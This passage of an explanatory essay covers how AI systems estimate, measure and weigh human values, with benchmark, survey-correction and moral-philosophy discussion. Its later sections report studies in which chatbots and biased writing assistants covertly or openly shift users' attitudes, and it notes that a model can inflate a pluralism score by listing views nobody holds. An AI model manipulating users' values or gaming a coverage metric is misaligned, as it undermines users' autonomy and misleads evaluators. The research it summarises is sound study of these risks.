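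### Estimating how much is still missing

Hidden-value tests cover only values that somebody has already stated. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives an idea of what remains. When each person names one value, the share of the population whose value hasn't come up yet is roughly

values named exactly once ÷ people asked.

Suppose 1,000 people each name the value that matters most to them, and 40 of the values come up only once. About 4 per cent of the population would then name a value that none of the 1,000 did. This is because, if the same 1,000 people were asked in a random order, there would be a 40 in 1,000 chance that the last person named a value nobody else had.

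The estimate gives a share of people, not the number of missing values. That 4 per cent could consist of 40 values each held by one person in 1,000, or 4,000 values each held by one in 100,000. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same value. An analyst who treats "kindness" and "being kind to animals" as different values will find more values mentioned only once than one who merges them. Values that people won't name to an interviewer don't enter the calculation.

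Developers could apply the same estimate to a model. If 1,000 simulated respondents each named a value and only two values came up exactly once, the estimate would be 0.2 per cent. Simulating more respondents would add almost no new values, although 4 per cent of additional real respondents would still name a new one.

### Measuring the range of views in an answer

Some tests check whether a model's answer to a contested question covers the range of views that people hold. OvertonBench takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider acceptable to voice. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains how it works. The benchmark has 60 questions, and for each one it sorts people into clusters by opinion. An answer covers a cluster if the cluster's members, on average, rate it highly enough as representing their view.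 The score is

clusters covered ÷ all clusters.

Each cluster counts equally, whatever its size. If three clusters contain 70, 25 and 5 per cent of people, an answer that covers only the first two scores 67 per cent even though it represents 95 per cent of people. The score is therefore sensitive to the loss of a small cluster, provided that cluster was among those identified.

The wording of the test also affects the result. In the original version, an AI judge decides whether a user would feel that the whole answer represents her view. In the 2026 paper, the judge instead decides whether the answer contains at least one view that matches hers. An answer that sets out five opposing views could easily fail the original version and pass the new one.

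A neutral, centrist answer may represent few people's opinions. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding that scores on this benchmark were moderately negatively correlated with political neutrality.

A model can easily inflate its coverage by listing every view it can generate, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend also checking that real people support the views. *DOCKET* (2026) measures both coverage and support for public comments on proposed US regulations. It measures coverage by recall, the share of people's viewpoints that appear in the model's comments, and support by precision, the share of the model's viewpoints that appear in people's comments.

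*DOCKET* draws on about 12 real comments per regulation. A view held by one commenter in twenty would be missing from 12 random comments 54 per cent of the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54), and a model that raised it would then lose precision even though people hold that view. A language model also merges similar viewpoints before scoring, reducing about 78 ways of framing an issue to about 25. If it merges an unusual argument with a familiar one, the score can't show whether the unusual argument was lost. Wu and Bodhwani advise checking automated judges against people, particularly on views that may be unfamiliar to the judge.

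Other measures are designed to avoid these problems. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares model-written reviews with separate sets of human reviews. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), the two sets are the same size, which is fair because any small group of people will also miss some views. The second paper's own measure compares a model's output with individual people's responses, so nobody has to define the categories beforehand.

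People can also say whether their own view is unusual. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Participants marked whether they thought theirs was a minority opinion. Every model's summaries represented these minority opinions less well than other opinions.

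### Correcting a model with a small human sample

Once a test has found an error, a developer can use the same human answers to correct it. The usual method is called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected average = model's average for everyone + (people's average − model's average) in the human sample.

Suppose a model estimates that 8 per cent of all users hold a value. In a random sample of 500 users, it estimates 9 per cent, but 20 per cent say they hold the value. The correction adds this 11-point difference to the original 8 per cent, giving 19 per cent.

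Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this on three questions, one each about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Uncorrected simulations missed the true averages by 35 to 86 per cent, depending on the simulation method. With 100 human answers and the best correction method, the error fell to between 3 and 5 per cent.

Most of the accuracy of the corrected estimates comes from the 100 people's answers. The best form of correction sets how much weight to give the model, and that weight averaged between 0.05 and 0.3 out of 1. The corrected estimates were only about as precise as estimates from 101 to 107 people without a model. Tigre and Souto found a similar problem in an earlier version of their own method. The term that should have corrected the model's answers cancelled out of the formula, and the results had looked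 good mainly because they were anchored to real people's answers. Anyone testing a correction should therefore also report the estimates from the human sample alone.

Correcting the average can increase the error for some groups. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one correction to everybody's estimated calorie intake, the error fell for six of the seven groups they examined, including men (from 13.9 to 8.7 per cent), but rose for women (from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent).

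A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a model puts support for a policy too low in the majority but gets the minority exactly right:

| | Share of people | True support | Model | After adding 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| Minority | 10% | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| Everyone | 100% | 23% | 14% | 23% |

The total is now correct, but the minority's figure is 9 points too high. A single correction does even worse when a model's errors go in opposite directions for different groups. In Tigre and Souto's data, one model understated Democrats' warmth towards the Democratic Party by 18.7 points and overstated Republicans' by 3.

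The human sample can also be a source of error. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used answers from 74 South Koreans to correct simulations of 1,392 others in a survey about COVID-19 misinformation. The correction improved the least accurate simulation but could make a good one worse. One simulation method had estimated average belief in false claims at 2.02 on a four-point scale, close to the true 2.04, and the correction moved the estimate to 2.11. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tested the correction method with deliberately skewed human samples. At every sample size, the corrected estimates had larger errors than the human answers alone.

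Choi and colleagues also trained a model on the 74 people's answers. They then checked whether the same traits went with skill at telling true claims from false ones in the real and simulated data. Agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.40 among conservatives. The figure for conservatives is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.65. Conservatives were about 15 per cent of the people tested, so a typical sample of 74 would include only about 11 of them. For a value held by one person in a thousand, a sample that size would usually include nobody who holds it, so the correction would have no data on such people.

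One remedy is to collect more human answers from the groups that the model predicts worst. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) do this in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, estimating each group's judgements separately. On ratings of politeness and offensiveness, their method improved the estimates for those groups compared with sampling everyone equally. Past results can suggest which groups a model is likely to predict poorly. For example, *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that predictions of average opinion were most accurate for moderates and got worse towards either political extreme.

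All of this assumes that the people who answer resemble those who don't. Tigre and Souto's current method relaxes that assumption by using a list of everyone invited. It predicts each person's answer, then adjusts the total by the errors seen among people who replied. A respondent from a group in which one person in four replies counts four times.

Tigre and Souto tested it by hiding some of the answers that 2,286 Americans had given about the two main parties. When the chance of a reply depended only on recorded traits (MAR), the estimates were almost exactly right, and about 95 per cent of the intervals contained the true figure. When it depended on the answer itself (MNAR), the estimates were off by more than 5 points out of 100, and fewer than 1 per cent of the intervals contained the true figure. Their rule in that case is to abandon the simulated panel or collect better human data.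 For values that people keep to themselves, that means using the bounds, sensitivity analysis and list experiments described earlier.

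## Where human values differ from missing data

All the tests in the previous section compare a model's guess with the person's real answer. DNA always has a real answer, because a genotype exists before anyone reads it. But a person who is asked about something she has never considered may have no preference until the question makes her form one.

### Preferences formed by the question

In their edited research collection *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available. An earlier article by Slovic, with the same title, illustrates this with a story about three baseball umpires. One says pitches "ain't nothing till I call them," while the other two say they call pitches as they see them or as they are.

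The best-known evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer one priced the riskier one higher. People seem to focus on the size of the prize when setting a price and on the chance of winning when choosing.

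The same thing happens in choices about saving lives. In another study that Slovic describes, 67 per cent of respondents chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other respondents saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. A developer would conclude that most people put lives before money, or the opposite, depending on which question they used.

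Some economists think that people have consistent preferences but need practice to discover them. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, traces this "discovered preference" hypothesis to Charles Plott. In its favour, Slovic reports that two teams eliminated the reversals between bets by using markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But when Sugden and three colleagues tested the hypothesis, other inconsistencies often survived repeated practice with real incentives, and people get little practice at decisions such as whether to refuse a ventilator.

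Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that context matters but argues that researchers have generalized too far. People find it hard to judge an option in isolation, so they fall back on comparisons, and their more stable preferences show up when they experience the option itself. *Preference construction and preference stability* replies that constructed preferences can be stable, because someone who works out her answer from the same convictions each time will keep reaching the same answer.

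Sugden quotes emails from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that suggest how to tell settled preferences from unsettled ones. Kahneman noticed that people who said they wouldn't replace a lost theatre ticket often changed their minds after considering whether they would still buy one if they had lost the same amount in cash. People who considered the cash first kept to their decision to buy. People apparently recognised one of the two answers as their own. But when people gave conflicting answers about a policy because it was described first in lives saved and then in lives lost, or the reverse, they were "dumbfounded" and couldn't say which answer was right.

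These were informal observations, but a developer could run the same check by asking a person about a value in two ways and showing her both answers. If she recognises one as hers, a model can be right or wrong about her value, but if she can't choose, there is no true value to recover, and measures such as the share of holders found don't apply to her. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions would probably give the same answer however a doctor asked, so the comparison with missing data fits convictions like hers much better than it fits unfamiliar trade-offs.

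### Preferences that questions can't bring out

People can also have a preference without being able to describe it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI system more effectively by making choices than by writing prompts. Two choices were enough to predict their preferences as well as a prompt did.

Sometimes people have to try something before they know whether they like it. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, simulated this with 646 people who spent a budget on imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed value, but players saw only a rough guess at it until they bought one. They learned the values of most fruits, but were least likely to learn those of fruits that seldom appeared. They also became too pessimistic, because they tried the fruits that looked good and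 corrected any overestimates, but never discovered which of the others they had underestimated. An assistant that rarely suggests an uncommon way to spend a holiday could leave some users unaware that they would enjoy it.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) tested whether AI shopping agents can help people with such preferences. Its benchmark, CoShop, has 300 simulated shoppers, each with one target item, which is a piece of clothing, a film or a book. At first, a shopper knows only a few of the features that matter to her. She can state some others if asked, but can judge some only after seeing examples and others only after an explanation, such as how two fabrics differ. The agent can talk with her for up to five turns before it recommends five items, from which she picks one.

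Shoppers using GPT-5.2 picked the right item 57.0 per cent of the time when questions could bring out all their preferences, but 27.7 per cent of the time when some preferences required examples or explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 94.3 per cent when it was given every preference at the start and 27.6 per cent when it had to help the shopper work them out. None of the five models tested volunteered an explanation of a technical feature. Newer models may do better, and part of the problem was easy to fix. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of example items with complete ones raised its success rate from 36 to 46 per cent.

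Saracay and colleagues also gave 25 people a simulated sweater-shopping task. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation of at least one of ten features. They could state a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent after an explanation.

Although Saracay and colleagues describe these preferences as constructed, each simulated shopper had a fixed target from the start, which is closer to Plott's view. The benchmark can therefore penalise an agent that steers a shopper towards the wrong item. A real shopper might come to like whatever the agent showed her, and then nobody could tell whether the agent had discovered her taste or created it.

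### When guesses change what people value

Guessing a person's values might change those values, whereas imputing a genotype does not change the person's DNA. If the values did change, a model later trained on them would make the same guess more often.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyse a simple version in which an AI system and its users all try to estimate the same number. Each user makes her own measurements and also consults the AI, whose estimate combines everyone's beliefs. She takes its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she told it, so she counts her own view twice. The AI then learns from her inflated confidence. With *M* users, the group becomes certain of a false answer if

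*M*λ₁λ₂ > 1,

where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's, relative to her own. With 100 users, it's enough for both weights to exceed 0.1. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

The proof concerns a question with a correct answer, so it doesn't show that rare values will disappear. But the double counting could happen with values too. An assistant might learn a common view from the people who hold it and repeat it back to them, and they might take this as independent support.

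Qiu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that summarised their opinions. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics tested. This is weak evidence about real people, because simulated respondents in the studies described earlier usually varied less than the people they stood in for.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed about a year of conversations with ChatGPT and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times a new version replaced an old one. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically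 significant. They call the evidence preliminary. Also, someone who stops discussing religion with a chatbot may be just as religious as before.

Experiments show more directly that AI suggestions can influence people. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested slanted continuations, and the attitudes they later reported had moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Autocomplete is close to preference guessing because it fills in what the writer might have been about to say. The researchers slanted the suggestions on purpose, but a model that always suggests the majority's view would also push everyone in one direction.

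In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI trained on biased judgements. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that talking to an AI about their feelings made people more likely to choose AI support later, even if they had first preferred a human.

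Moral judgements can shift too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with a chatbot. When the chatbot argued for stricter standards, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, ratings fell by about half a point. The study was small, and the chatbot had instructions to persuade, which an assistant guessing someone's preferences normally doesn't have.

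The best evidence against a strong effect comes from a much larger experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot to use as they liked. The chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, those participants' attitudes had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued the case moved attitudes about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations.

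One reason is that 40 per cent of the people in the stealth group never saw the policy mentioned. But people whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more of the arguments and were no more persuaded, and weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. Velez and colleagues tested persuasion on one policy, whereas an assistant makes assumptions in almost every conversation. Still, an unspoken assumption contains no argument, so there is little reason to expect it to change a firm conviction.

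Weak preferences may be easier to change. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) cite research showing that people often like an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no clear preference beforehand. A visitor with no settled tastes who accepts a museum itinerary may come to think of herself as a museum lover.

A value can also fade from the data without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 10 per cent of users want something other than the assistant's default, but half of them accept the default because correcting it is a nuisance. The recorded share will be 5 per cent. If developers retrain the model on those records, its estimate will stay at 5 per cent as long as half of these users keep correcting the default. It will fall further only if something makes them less likely to object, such as a more confident model or a default that is harder to change. Developers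 can prevent this by recording whether a user asked for something or merely accepted it.

### Recording, serving and weighing a value

Geneticists want an accurate genotype even if it includes a variant that causes disease, because recording a variant doesn't endorse it. A model that records a person's value must also decide whether to serve it, by answering that person in line with it, and whether to weigh it, by letting it influence decisions that affect other people.

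The right treatment depends on whether a rare entry is a mistake, a conviction or a wish to harm:

| Rare entry | Record it? | Serve its holder by it? | Weigh it in decisions for others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box ticked by accident | Only after checking | No | No |
| Refusal of blood transfusions | Yes | Yes | A hospital might stock alternatives, but not deny blood to other patients |
| A wish to hurt a neighbour | Yes, as a fact about what people want | No | Only as a danger to guard against |

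Mistakes in recorded preferences are hard to spot because people may defend them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and explain why. In 200 cases, Wu secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the time, and some praised the rejected answer. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered Swedish voters' answers to a political survey, and the voters detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes. Asking someone to justify a recorded preference is therefore a poor check, and it is better to ask the original question again from scratch.

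Recording a person's values can also be dangerous, even when the record is accurate. In some places, a person could lose her job or her freedom if a file links her name to a religion or sexuality. Developers who only want to know how common a value is can keep anonymous totals, and an assistant can let users state a value for one conversation without storing it.

Even a genuine preference may not deserve to be served. Kanwal and Tran point out that public health programmes treat a smoker's wish for cigarettes as partly the product of addiction, and that feminist and critical race scholars question preferences formed under inequality. Such doubts are reasonable in clear cases, but a developer could use the same argument to dismiss any unusual conviction as distorted. If an adult understands her choice and it mainly affects her, the developer should have strong evidence before overriding it.

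### How much a rare value should count

Suppose an assistant orders lunch for an office of 100 people, one of whom can't eat pork for religious reasons. It has to weigh her value against everyone else's only if they must all share one dish, because otherwise it can order her a separate meal.

One approach is to weight each value by the number of people who hold it. This treats people as equals and stops a small group from dictating to everyone else. The main objection is that small benefits to many people can outweigh a serious loss to one. If 99 people wanted pork every day and one woman couldn't eat it, she would get a lunch she could eat one day in a hundred. Counting how strongly people feel doesn't always prevent this. If each of the 99 gains one point from pork and she loses 50, the total still favours pork by 49 points. The inequality-averse formula described earlier would give her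 loss more weight.

Supporters of adding up preferences must also decide whether malicious ones count. The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977) for excluding preferences based on sadism, envy or malice. Excluding them requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from numbers.

A second position is that some claims are protected no matter how many people would benefit from overriding them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" over the general good. If religious freedom is such a right, the office never orders a dish she can't eat. The main objection is that somebody has to decide which claims to protect. A majority may leave out values it has never heard of, and if enough people have protected claims about food, there may be no dish that satisfies them all. Protection also has limits when other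 people are affected. Courts generally respect an adult's refusal of a blood transfusion, but they have often allowed doctors to give one to a child against a parent's wishes.

John Stuart Mill makes a different case for dissenting opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that humanity would be no more justified in silencing one dissenter than she would be in silencing humanity. Her opinion may be true or contain part of the truth, and even if it is false, arguing with it helps others understand why they believe what they do. Mill also wanted people to be free to try unusual ways of living, so that others could learn from the results.

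Mill's argument supports recording rare values and letting people hear about them, but it doesn't entitle their holders to a share of the lunches. Mill also allowed limits on speech that leads directly to harm. In his example, people may publish the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but not shout it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The main objection to his argument is that it assumes open discussion usually helps people reach the truth. When it doesn't, much of the harm falls on the people whom a false opinion attacks.

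These positions conflict less in practice than in theory. An assistant could follow Mill when it describes a debate, respect protected claims when it helps an individual, and go by how many people prefer each option when it chooses the music for an office party. The positions still conflict when protecting one person's claim would leave many others much worse off, and better guesses about what people value can't resolve that conflict.

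### Whether guessing from group membership is itself a wrong

Better guesses could be part of the problem, because a person may object to being judged by her group even when the guess is correct. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. If most of the Black people at the club were staff, her guess may have been statistically reasonable, but she still insulted him. The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief about someone can wrong her even if the evidence supports it. The autonomy objection to predicting patients' wishes rests on a similar concern.

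An assistant could leave wine out of a recipe because the user's name sounds Muslim. This is a mistake if she drinks wine, but even if she doesn't, she may resent that the assistant decided this from her name instead of treating her as someone with views of her own.

The usual reply is that ignoring her name doesn't make the assistant neutral. It would then assume she wants what most people want, which is also a guess based on other people and will more often be wrong for members of a minority. This is a good reply when a mistake would be serious. But a default that applies to everyone doesn't single her out, and she can correct it without first learning that the assistant had inferred her religion.

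The objection is therefore strongest when an assistant acts on a guess without telling the user. It is much weaker if the assistant tells every user that the sauce contains wine and offers a substitute, because then it doesn't need to infer anyone's religion. This works for alcohol because many people avoid it. But a recipe that listed every rare objection to every ingredient would be unreadable, so the assistant would still have to choose which ones to mention.
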